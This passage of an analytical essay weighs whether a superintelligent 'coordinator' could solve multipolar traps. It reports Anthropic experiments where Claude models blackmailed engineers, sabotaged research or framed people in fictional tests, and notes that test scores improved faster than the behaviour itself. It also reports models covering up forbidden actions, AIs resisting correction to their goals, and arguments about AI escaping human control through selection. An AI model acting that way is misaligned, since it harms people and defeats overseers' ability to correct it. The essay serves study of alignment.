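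This is a good answer to the claim that a definable goal must be incomplete. But an AI has to act on its own estimate of what people would want, and the more plans it compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are equally good, and its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, the gap grows to almost 5 points.

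An AI that accounts for its uncertainty about what matters can do better. In the two-good example, an AI that knows *x* matters and gives *y* a 50% chance of mattering just as much maximizes expected value by spending 8 on *x* and 2 on *y*. If *y* does matter, the result is worth 4.24, about 95% of the best possible. Even if the AI gives *y* only a 10% chance, the result in that case is 3.46, which is still better than ignoring *y*. But this helps only with goods the AI has considered, so it will still spend nothing on *y* if it has never thought of it.

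The first remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the robot to improve the attributes on its list while leaving every other attribute unchanged, which would protect even things nobody has thought of. They acknowledge that this is hard when the other attributes are numerous and unknown. It is even harder for a coordinator, whose job is to change how the world works. Ending overfishing alone would alter diets, coastal towns and the populations of many other species.

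Their second remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new goal or switch it off. Each new goal covers the attributes that matter most then, relative to the resources they use. Starting from 8 of *x* and 2 of *y*, moving one unit from *x* to *y* loses about 0.18 of utility and gains about 0.32, so the person tells the robot to increase *y*, then checks again. Repeating this in small steps leads to the best split, 5 of each, even though the robot never has a complete goal.

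Their guarantee requires a robot that obeys the off switch, doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to check its work. If the robot may waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The person must also be able to see *y* and recognize its importance, and Schmachtenberger expects people to fail at this. Correction therefore works best for damage that people can see early and reverse, and it could not have helped a species that died out before anyone knew it existed.

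### Which machines the argument reaches

Schmachtenberger says that thinking about everything that matters is no longer optimization, and that "optimization is actually the wrong framework". On this reading, his argument applies to any system that maximizes a fixed set of measures. It is a weaker objection to a system that learns what people care about, acts cautiously and accepts correction.

Extending the argument to all machines would require showing that no machine can have the wisdom he describes. If wisdom means perceiving the whole without any model of it, computers seem excluded because they work by manipulating representations. But people may not perceive the world without models either. They also overlook whatever their habits and theories leave out, and Schmachtenberger himself warns that everyone's models are smaller than reality. If that limitation rules out a wise machine, it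 may also rule out a wise council.

He doesn't claim that much. When Hagens asked him whether anyone could program an AI for wisdom, he called this the alignment question and turned to the dangers of general AI. He never said it was impossible, and later allowed that a group with the right goal might build an aligned system.

The argument also applies less to some proposed coordinators than to others. An AI that only verifies a treaty doesn't need to know everything that matters, but any gap in a governing AI's understanding affects the whole world. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) aims only for an AI that would not go rogue even if it could succeed. His first step is to make sure it follows instructions when going rogue isn't a real option. Such an AI could leave most questions of value to people, but it would not be the Gardener that Alexander hoped for.

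### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Schmachtenberger's distinction has a rough counterpart in AI training. Developers can show a model how to behave in particular situations, or they can try to teach it why some behaviour is better, hoping it will use the same judgement elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared these approaches in Anthropic's models.

Their tests gave a model in a fictional workplace a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 very similar stories in which the AI behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the stories also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

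Their most efficient training material, which looked much less like the tests, showed an AI giving careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. It brought the rate down to about 1%, achieving as much with 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) as the stories with reasons did with 85 million. The model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the tests. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

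The researchers also found a small version of the problem Schmachtenberger describes, in which a model's test results improved more than the behavior the tests were supposed to measure. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

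This is good evidence that teaching reasons carries over to new situations better than teaching answers. It is weaker evidence of wisdom in Schmachtenberger's sense, because everyone already knew that blackmail was wrong and the model only had to apply that knowledge under pressure. A closer test would give a model a respectable goal with a harmful side effect not mentioned in its instructions or training, and check whether the model identified it. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests don't cover, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

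Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging, but the two accounts are compatible, because one method can generalize better than another and still not generalize well enough. Lindsey's team also has to investigate real failures, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

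Lindsey reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes them harder to correct, because people who read only what a model writes may miss what led to its decision. His team is working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the experiments with Kutasov, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human, though he calls it a close decision. He is still very worried about future systems.

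### Raising a machine to be wise

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto known for his work on what he calls the meaning crisis, is close to Schmachtenberger but does not conclude that wisdom must remain with people. He wants people to mentor machines. In *NEW AI Book*, Vervaeke and Coyne announced the four-part work *Mentoring the Machines*, beginning in August 2023. They later discussed the book, which is about how to align AI with human flourishing, with the physicist Brian Keating in a conversation also titled *Mentoring the Machines*.

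*AI Alignment Requires Cultivating Wisdom, Not Encoding Rules* gives the fullest version of the idea. It is an AI-assisted summary that names no speaker but closely matches Vervaeke's proposal. It assumes that a system able to revise its own thinking when it finds better reasons will eventually overcome any values people impose on it. It concludes that people should first decide whether to build such a system at all. If they build one, they should raise it as they raise their children, and direct it toward truth and goodness instead of a fixed set of human preferences.

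On this account, children learn to care about honesty by seeing it in people they admire, and rules alone aren't enough. Great intelligence doesn't guarantee that a mind will care about honesty either, because a very intelligent mind can be very good at deceiving itself. AI learns from what people write, most of which is useful but not wise, so humanity would also have to produce better examples for it to learn from.

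Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 fictional stories, many of them about an AI that sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. The stories described the AI's inner life as well as its actions. Adding them to other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. With the best combination of documents and stories, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. But an AI wrote the stories, so humanity didn't have to become wiser first. And even after such training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they may have learned to describe Claude's values without adopting them.

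Vervaeke is not confident that present systems can become wise. According to the description of his lecture *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), language models have a form of general intelligence but lack bodies, caring and "participatory knowing", which is roughly the understanding that comes from taking part in something. If wisdom depends on caring about what happens, better reasoning might not be enough to make a model that only predicts and plans wise. This leaves open whether people could build a different kind of machine that does care.

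In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Johnson and Grossmann (2026) propose fostering wisdom in AI, especially "wise metacognition", which is thinking well about one's own thinking. In the budget example, it would mean noticing that all the evidence of success concerned *x*, and looking for what had become worse before spending any more. This proposal is easier to test because researchers could measure whether a model does this without first settling whether it perceives the world as an undivided whole.

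Mentoring a superintelligence also has a danger that giving it a list of rules doesn't. If it pursued goodness instead of what people prefer, it might conclude that they should live in a way they would hate. It might be right, as a good parent sometimes is, or it might be making a mistake that people couldn't understand well enough to correct. Parents are stronger than their child for years and can usually tell whether the child is becoming kinder, but the mentors of a fast-improving AI might have only months before it became stronger than they are.

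## Whether a coordinator would stay as it was built

A superintelligence that came to power with good goals would still have to keep them. Two arguments about whether it could give the coordinator's supporters reason to worry. Forrest Landry, the philosopher behind much of Schmachtenberger's contrast between technology and evolution, argues that no system could keep its goals good. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue almost the reverse in *AGI and lock-in*, that AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years.

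### Selection without wanting anything

Landry calls his argument "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the physical material a system runs on. He explained it to Rutt in March 2023 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 181*). The argument doesn't require an AI to want anything, unlike the rationalists' worry that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to survive and gather resources. Landry compares machines to the earliest cells. None of those cells wanted to reproduce, and many probably couldn't, but everything alive today descends from the ones that reproduced. Rutt offered a version in which a few of 10,000 AI systems in 2050 happen to expand and improve themselves, and by 2100 those few dominate. Landry agreed that this was his argument, and added that the machines could be a tenth as intelligent as people.

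Will Petillo, who doesn't say whether he believes the argument, sets it out in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. In short form:

1. No system can fully sense, model or act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects it can't foresee.
3. Among these effects will be parts that do more to grow than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours such parts over those that serve the original goals.
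5. Holding them back takes more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that are best at sustaining themselves gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have the advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values its makers gave it.

The AI in this argument is a population of chips, programs, robots and factories, and its parts can compete even if it has no outside rivals. Alexander's Gardener was supposed to stop the kind of competition in which rats on an island outbreed each other. Landry's objection amounts to saying that the Gardener's own parts would compete in the same way.

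The damage to living things comes from step 7. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, recorded 17 days later, Landry pointed out that making machines involves temperatures from 500 to over 1,500 degrees Celsius, and that computers run best in cold, dry, sterile surroundings, while living things need water and something close to room temperature. He concluded that whatever machines do to meet their own needs will tend to harm life. Rutt doubted the harm would be large, since all the world's chip factories would probably fit into 100 square miles, and farming has done far more damage. Landry answered that pollution spreads well beyond the factory, and that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in under 400 years. Rutt replied that exponential growth stops when it has to. Reaching that temperature in under 400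 years would take growth of more than 5% a year, far above the average of the past thousand years.

Landry expects the whole process to take centuries, and *The Control Problem*, an essay by his student Remmelt Ellen, gives his estimate as less than 500 years. A simple calculation shows how parts with a small advantage could become common in that time. If one part in a million tends to spread, and parts like it multiply 3% faster each year than the others, they will make up half of the total after about 470 years.

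### Whether a singleton has anything to select

In the interviews, people start the process themselves. Companies and armies want better AI, so they automate its design, then its factories, then its supply chains. Rutt suggested that people could forbid AI to modify itself and keep control of those supply chains, so that they could always switch it off. Landry thought this would work for a while, but that people, like any barrier, would eventually let some changes through. Each change would make the machines slightly better at persisting, and competition would discourage anyone from reversing it.

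This part of the argument is much weaker against a coordinator, whose purpose is to end that competition. If it banned fully automated chip factories, no one could get ahead by building them. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's series of essays, also limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. The theory would not cover an AI that only verifies treaties and depends on factories run by people, but it might cover a governing superintelligence that maintained itself for centuries.

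A reader of Ellen's essay argued that selection would not operate even then, because an aligned singleton would notice the danger and make sure that its own decisions determined conditions on Earth, rather than whatever happened to spread. The reader added that before acting, the singleton could design a successor with enough error correction to keep its copies uncorrupted until the end of the universe.

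This confidence is reasonable because selection requires parts that differ and pass their differences on. If a factory makes every replacement chip from one verified design, a chip that happens to last longer doesn't pass that trait on, so its 3% advantage never grows, however long the coordinator lasts.

Ellen replied that the reader was assuming what was in dispute. Error correction works well on stored bits, but an error is harder to define in a neural network, and harder still in an automated economy. Monitoring what code does also takes more code, which has side effects of its own. Worst of all, inspection removes only the variants it can detect, so the others are left to spread. If the coordinator finds and removes 99.9% of the spreading parts in the example above, the remaining parts start at one in a billion and take about 700 years to reach half of the total instead of 470, a delay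 of about 230 years.

Ellen compares a variant that escapes inspection to the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which makes infected rats approach the smell of cats. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but never notices the change. He thinks AI variants would be even harder to remove because many would help the larger system grow, so the safeguards would hold it back.

Both replies have some merit, and which is right depends largely on how the coordinator learns. A single verified design can prevent hardware from inheriting changes. But a coordinator that governs a changing world has to learn, and it would be wasteful if its parts couldn't copy lessons from each other. Suppose one planning program tends to request more computing power, gets it, and so produces more of the plans that other programs imitate. That tendency can spread without any chip reproducing. The coordinator could prevent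 this by checking every lesson centrally before other parts adopted it. It would learn more slowly, but it could accept that because it would have no rivals.

Another reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked why an aligned superintelligence wouldn't foresee that it would become dangerous and shut itself down. Landry answered that this assumes an AI can be aligned and stay aligned, which he denies. Petillo answered more helpfully that an AI still in a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators to abandon the project, but one that already ran the world might find that shutting down favoured whichever parts were hardest to switch off.

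### A proof or an argument

Landry told Rutt that the outcome was certain. *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety*, a lay summary of his dialogue *No People as Pets*, calls long-term external alignment "strictly impossible". This claim is much stronger than saying that drift is a serious danger, and it depends on step 5.

Petillo and Ellen identify that step as the main point of disagreement. Critics say small errors needn't add up. Engineers keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by having backups and working well within a system's limits, and a superintelligence should do this better. Landry responded by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, despite the extra scrutiny that followed two earlier disasters. He argued that failures happen where nobody thought to look. That is true, but most aircraft land safely, and an accident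 that surprised everyone shows only that control was imperfect.

In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo says the critics are considering the wrong kind of error. Engineers have mostly succeeded in stopping jets from crashing, but have made much less effort to control what jets do to society, including how military uses have shaped later designs. A coordinator would need to control these wider effects too, and it couldn't model them exactly, because it would be part of the world it was modelling. Petillo compares two physical systems. The motions of many gas molecules average out, so their pressure is easy to predict, but with three bodies orbiting each other, a tiny measurement error grows until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the orbits, no amount of intelligence will make long forecasts reliable. Still, a coordinator may not need long forecasts if it can correct small errors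 as they arise, just as a driver can stay on the road without predicting the next hour's traffic.

Landry also relies on Rice's theorem, the mathematical result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property (apart from properties that all programs share or all lack). Landry concludes that nobody can establish that an AI will be even 10% aligned for ten minutes. Rutt objected that engineers can't prove that a bridge will survive every earthquake either, so they make it safe enough. Landry replied that models of bridges get closer to the truth as engineers refine them, whereas there is no such approximation for AI. When Rutt proposed sending a model a million test questions, Landry said the results would stop being representative once the model's answers affected its later inputs. For instance, people publish what a chatbot writes, and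 its successors train on it.

His point about testing is good, but he concludes more from Rice's theorem than it proves. The theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, and people can choose to build only programs they can check. A coordinator could also refuse any change to itself that it couldn't verify. That might restrict it severely, and someone would still have to define "safe", but Rice's theorem doesn't show that such a coordinator is impossible.

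*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down a related argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy into its premises. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. A self-modifying system could also store pieces of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover them. But perpetual motion would break known laws of physics, while nobody has identified a law that permanent safety would break. The software also might not need to be free of bugs, since not every bug would kill everyone.

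In a comment collected in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, Petillo condenses the dilemma into a formula,

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*.

Here *y* is AI's effect on the world, *x* is its capability, *a* is how fast its power of control grows, and *b* is how fast the amount to be controlled grows. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a capability of 10 gives −90, and more capability makes things worse. Swapping the exponents gives +90. Landry's conclusion follows if *b* is always larger than *a*, but nobody has measured either number.

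Living bodies provide some evidence that control can keep up with growth-seeking parts. Petillo compares such parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys. Whales have vastly more cells than people, yet they don't get proportionally more cancer. However, whales' defences evolved through selection against countless animals with worse ones, and with only one coordinator there would be no others to select among.

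Petillo writes that proving step 5 is beyond the scope of his essay, and Ellen writes that his own essay includes no formal reasoning. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked whether readers would recognize an unfamiliar proof if they saw one, and said they first had to understand the argument's general shape. He mentioned Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also required a new way of reasoning. But Gödel published a proof that other mathematicians could check. Until someone does the same for step 5, Landry's argument makes it plausible that a coordinator could drift but doesn't prove that it must.

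### Goals that last a million years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could keep an institution's goals from changing. Institutions lose their original purposes partly because members die and their successors understand the purpose differently. An AI doesn't have to die, and because computers can copy information exactly, an institution could store a detailed record of its goals, correct errors in it, and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all. The paper concludes that institutions with such AI could competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt them.

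The paper claims only that this would be technologically feasible, not that it will happen. It also filled a gap in Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI may make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky had called lock-in a weak point of his case. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to informal notes by Riedel.

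Error correction is so powerful because small risks accumulate over time. Suppose a system has a 1% chance per decade of a change in its goals that nobody corrects. The chance that it gets through 1,000 years without one is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

Now suppose that three copies vote each decade, and the majority restores any copy that has changed. The goals are lost only if at least two copies change in the same decade, which has a probability of

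3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

More copies reduce the risk much further, provided that their errors are independent.

| Copies | Chance of loss per decade | Intact after 1,000 years | Intact after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | almost none |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | almost none |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The copies must also vote often. If three copies waited 1,000 years before voting, each would have a 63% chance of having changed, and the chance that most of them had changed would be 70%, so voting would be less reliable than using a single copy.

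Adding copies doesn't protect against errors that all the copies share. If a tenth of the original risk comes from such errors, a risk of 0.1% per decade remains even with a billion copies. The goals then have at most a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. Identical copies are especially likely to share errors, because they have the same blind spots and the same bad argument will mislead them all.

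Landry and Finnveden's group are partly addressing different questions. The coordinator's stored goals can stay intact while the system that interprets them changes. If the goal is to protect "people", the coordinator will one day have to decide whether that includes a digital copy of someone's mind, and no backup contains the answer. It could run a sealed copy of its original self and ask. But the original would know nothing of what had happened since, and teaching it enough to judge would expose it to whatever had changed the others. Even if every copy agreed on the goal, the coordinator's factories might still have harmful effects that none of the copies had noticed. Error correction is therefore a strong answer to the claim that stored goals must decay, but a weaker one to the claim that their effects will escape control.

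### Staying open to correction

Reliable copying can preserve mistaken goals as well as good ones, so an oversight in the first version could last as long as the institution does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that an AI's goals must therefore be "corrigible" as well as good, meaning that they can adapt to new information while staying stable as the AI improves itself. People's understanding of their own needs has changed repeatedly, so today's best attempt to define good goals will probably look wrong later. But the paper predicts that values will become locked in by default, because an AI judges any proposed change by its existing values and so sees it as a loss.

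This doesn't contradict Landry, because an AI can resist only the changes it notices. A coordinator could block every deliberate attempt to correct it while its behaviour slowly became unsafe without it or anyone else noticing.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) explores how an AI could either keep its top-level goals or change them only gradually, with at least probabilistic guarantees. The paper considers having one AI guard another's goals, but expresses doubt that this would work at or above the human level. Limiting how fast goals change still allows them to move far over time. Goals that move one unit a year in random directions will typically be about 10 units from where they started after a century, but they will be 100 units away if something keeps pushing them in the same direction. The kind of selection Landry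 describes would be such a push.

People could also keep the power to change the goals themselves. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious mistake at the start, and an 80% chance that people would find and fix it within a century. But each century in which they can change the goals also brings a 5% chance that they ruin them. If people make the goals permanent immediately, the risk stays at 30%. If they wait one century, it falls to about 11%. If they never make the goals permanent, the risk depends on whether they can reverse their own errors. If they can't, the chance of a ruinous change reaches 40% after 1,000 years, and making the goals permanent on the first day would have been safer. If they can undo such a change as easily as an original mistake, the chance that the goals are bad at any given time settles at about 6%.

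The most dangerous changes are therefore those that prevent further changes, as when someone seizes the system and locks everyone else out. The methods in the lock-in paper might be better used if the copies preserved the coordinator's willingness to accept correction, and the rules about who may correct it, rather than a complete set of values. Some constitutions similarly make their amendment procedure especially hard to change. A short rule is also easier to check than a full account of what matters. But willingness to be corrected can drift too, and Landry would expect it to be among the first things lost, since a part that resists being switched off is more likely to survive.

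Openness also helps only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. But they would rely on the coordinator for much of what they knew, and after a few generations everyone entitled to correct it would have grown up in a world it had shaped. They could judge better if the coordinator had preserved other kinds of society for comparison, as Bostrom suggested a good singleton might.

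## What people would lose under a coordinator that worked

Suppose none of these failures happens: the builders finish the coordinator safely, nobody captures it, and it keeps pursuing what is good for everyone. Fish stocks recover and arms races end. Schmachtenberger and some of the writers around him would still object, because people would no longer be running their own affairs.

In his 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger describes democracies and markets as systems of collective intelligence, in which many people together work out what to do. He wants AI to make these systems wiser without "disintermediating" the people in them, which means cutting them out, as booking websites did to travel agents. He doesn't want "an AI overlord that runs everything". Two villages that quarrel over a river might each report their needs to a coordinator and get a fair ruling without ever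 meeting. They would have water but would have learned nothing about settling their next quarrel.

Stein has helped write the fullest case that this kind of learning matters, under the pen name David J. Temple, which he shares with the spiritual writer Marc Gafni. Ken Wilber, who created a philosophy called Integral Theory, joined them for the book *First Principles and First Values* (2024). In *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, Temple calls the metacrisis "a crisis of maturation", in which humanity must become wise enough to use its enormous technological power or it will destroy itself. Temple also warns that, short of extinction, AI used for social control could "trap us in subhuman forms of life". *Homo Amor Manifesto* (2025), which carries the same introduction, names both dangers in a chapter title, "The Death of Humanity and the Death of Our Humanity".

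Temple also holds that value is built into the universe and that even subatomic particles have a kind of desire for union. Readers can doubt this and still accept the point about maturity. A more serious difficulty is that Temple is mainly attacking a different threat. *First Principles and First Values*, a reader's overview with the same title as the book, describes that threat as a powerful few controlling everyone else through surveillance and bioengineering. A benevolent coordinator wouldn't do that, so the objection needs a reason to think even honest help can do damage.

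There are three possible reasons to object even to a coordinator that worked, and people often conflate them. Self-government may be good in itself. Practising it may build abilities that people need. And people who have lost those abilities may be unable to correct the coordinator when it makes a mistake. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

### Help that cancels out effort

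Yudkowsky worried about this long before the metacrisis writers took up AI. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he imagines a very powerful AI whose goal is for a woman to have at least $1 million. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250 and leaves. Although she seems to have earned almost all of the money herself, the AI would have given her the whole million if it had predicted that she would do nothing. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives her a flat $1 million and lets her keep whatever she earns on top.

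| She earns | Total with a top-up to $1 million | Total with a flat gift of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

A flat gift interferes with a person's life less than a top-up that brings her income to a fixed level, even if the gift is far more generous, because every dollar she earns still makes a difference. A coordinator could affect a town the way the top-up affects her. If it guaranteed the town a certain standard of living and compensated for whatever the council decided, the council could keep meeting and voting without affecting how well people lived.

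Yudkowsky himself points out an awkward consequence of the example. Suppose the second AI chose the flat gift because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. She would do the same work and receive the same money, but the AI would have settled the outcome in advance. Her freedom then seems to depend on how the AI reached its decision, even if she could observe no difference. One of his readers suggested asking instead what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. That seems a better test, since people could check it by changing what they do.

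Yudkowsky accepts that people can care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. He sensibly limits the claim, saying that he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer. Independence movements have usually wanted self-rule, not just better administration, so many people evidently do care who governs them. But if self-government is one good among several, people might reasonably give up some of it to avoid extinction. Losing it therefore counts against the coordinator, but may not be enough reason to reject it.

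Yudkowsky had put the worry more strongly a few days earlier in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), which discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In these books, superintelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful society whose human citizens live in perfect health for about 400 years and ask a Mind how to get whatever they want. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the children who are supposed to be the heroes merely accompany him. He argues that people need "a destiny to make for themselves", and that small jobs a Mind could do better in a moment can't provide one.

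A reader replied that the Culture's people do need the Minds, because something has to stop the kind of glory-hungry conquerors who have wrecked human societies throughout history. The same argument can be made for a coordinator. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of it. He had an imaginary critic say that the Culture couldn't keep its wealth and safety without the Minds, and he answered that the Minds are then a necessary evil. The critic denies having said so, but "necessary evil" is a reasonable description of what someone who makes this argument would be accepting.

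### Abilities that need practice

The claim about abilities is easier to examine because it concerns what people can do. In the podcast episode *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, Rutt and Stein discuss how a tool can either build a skill or replace it. Stein, who is dyslexic, had a pocket digital dictionary as a child. He typed in his best guess at a word and got back the spelling and the meaning, so he learned to write words he had only heard. He contrasts this with lifting weights in a powered exoskeleton, which lets the wearer lift more but leaves them no stronger when the machine breaks.

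Rutt learned to fly in his retirement without looking at a GPS, even on a 200-mile solo trip. A student who relied on one would have reached the same airports but with a shallower skill. The difference shows up only when the GPS is gone, and by then it may be too late to learn to navigate without it.

Rutt also raised the best objection, which is that everyone depends on skills they don't have. He could repair the wiring in his house but had no idea how to build an industrial generator, and he didn't think learning to make stone tools was worth hurting his knuckles. So anyone who argues that people under a coordinator would lose abilities also has to say which abilities matter.

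The skills of self-government might include hearing out an opponent, judging conflicting evidence and accepting a lost vote. People also need these skills in marriages and workplaces, so they are worth more than flint-knapping, and people can practise them outside politics. Handing arms control to an AI would deprive few people of practice, because hardly anyone negotiates arms treaties now. If the AI also settled quarrels between neighbours, almost everyone would lose practice.

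Stein worries most about children. He accepts that a robot nanny might do better than a human one at first, and that the child might get fewer burns from the stove and learn three languages. But he asks how the child will relate to other people at 18, after learning to be a person mostly from a machine. He thinks the harm could go unnoticed until it was too late to repair. No generation has grown up that way, so there is no direct evidence of whether it would be harmful or harmless.

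In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if machines could do everything better. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs, from deep redundancy, in which their leisure activities can lose their purpose too. Exercise would be harder to justify if a pill did the same for the body, and even parents might wonder whether a machine would raise their child better. People could still set themselves goals that count only if they do the work, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also keep promises and traditions that require them to act in person.

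Games could preserve a good deal of skill. A town might run a mock parliament, just as some people still practise archery. It is less clear whether games would produce maturity, because players can start again after a bad decision. Having to live with the consequences, as a town that governs itself must, may be part of how people learn to take responsibility.

### Losing the means to correct it

The loss of ability would matter even to someone who cared only about safety. Suppose the coordinator makes one serious mistake a century. Nobody alive when it happens will have any experience of correcting one, and after decades of good decisions few people will be checking for mistakes. A more reliable coordinator would give people even less practice. Drills would help, as they do for airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures that most of them never face. The coordinator could also leave whole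 areas of policy to people so that they stayed used to governing, but it would have to accept worse decisions in those areas, perhaps for a very long time.

People also need some leverage. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover, even if AI improves only in small steps. Today people influence governments and companies openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because these institutions can't function without them. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work and thought.

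An example shows how being needed protects people. Suppose a government could save 10% of its revenue by neglecting schools and hospitals, but its workers would then produce a fifth less. If taxes on workers supply 80% of its revenue, neglect costs it 16% and saves 10%, so even a selfish government will look after them. If machines do most of the work and workers' taxes supply only 5%, neglect costs 1% and still saves 10%. Voters may be just as angry, but the government has much less reason to fear a strike.

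A well-meaning coordinator would look after people whether it needed them or not, and it could make governments and companies do the same. In that respect it would remedy gradual disempowerment. But people's welfare would depend on its goals alone, and nothing else would protect them if those goals were slightly wrong.

Handing control to a carefully built coordinator would at least be deliberate, and that may still be safer than losing control by accident. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on this work, argues that if people get through the initial dangers of AI, they would have to either keep control of the future while AI became better than them at almost everything, or plan for a future they don't control and try to make it a good one. It considers the second option possible but very hard, and expects an unplanned loss of control to go worse.

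### Fixed rules and free lives

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI improve the rules of the world and then leave people alone. He took the idea from courts that follow precedent, even though later judges know more than earlier ones. The usual justification is that people can plan their lives only if they can predict what the law will do. He made a similar point about gravity. People know it has no exceptions, so they learn how it works and build better aeroplanes, but if a helpful god were available, they would pray for a safe flight instead.

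For example, a coordinator might forbid anyone to take more than a tenth of a fish stock in a year and otherwise stay out of fishing. A town could divide its catch among ten boats, sell its share or leave the fish alone. The town's decisions would have real consequences, including bad ones. This design answers much of the claim that self-government is good in itself, and it leaves people plenty of practice at governing themselves.

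It works less well for rules that need interpretation. One reader of the essay pointed out that the improvements people want involve complicated concepts such as harm, so a mind might have to apply them, and people would again live under its judgement. Anyone can understand a rule against catching more than a tenth of the fish, but enforcing a ban on research that could destroy civilization requires judging every doubtful project, and scientists might be unable to predict the verdicts.

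Stability is also hard to combine with ending multipolar traps, because technology keeps creating new ones. Rules written in 1900 would not have covered engineered viruses. If the coordinator never changes its rules, it will miss the next trap, but if it changes them whenever it sees one coming, people can't plan around them. It could compromise by changing them rarely and giving long notice. A commenter on the essay suggests a useful limit on the law's length, which is that one person should be able to read all of it in a month.

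Yudkowsky's worry about overbearing help affected what he wanted people to build but didn't turn him against superintelligence. He and Soares now oppose building it soon because they expect it to kill everyone. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, still says humanity should build it "someday", after learning far more.

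### How much choice the traps leave

All these objections compare life under a coordinator with self-government. The strongest reply is that people caught in multipolar traps don't govern themselves now. A skipper who wants to save the fish can stay in harbour and go bankrupt, but can't choose for every boat to hold back. Enforcement would make that choice available. Self-government therefore needs enforcement as well as debate, because even if all the skippers voted to fish less, the vote would change nothing unless it was enforced.

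One of Schmachtenberger's own examples supports this reply. In the 2023 conversation, he says Tibet's old culture ended because China had the technology to invade and was willing to use it, not because China's culture gave its people a more fulfilling life. An authority that had prevented the invasion would have left the Tibetans freer to live as they chose.

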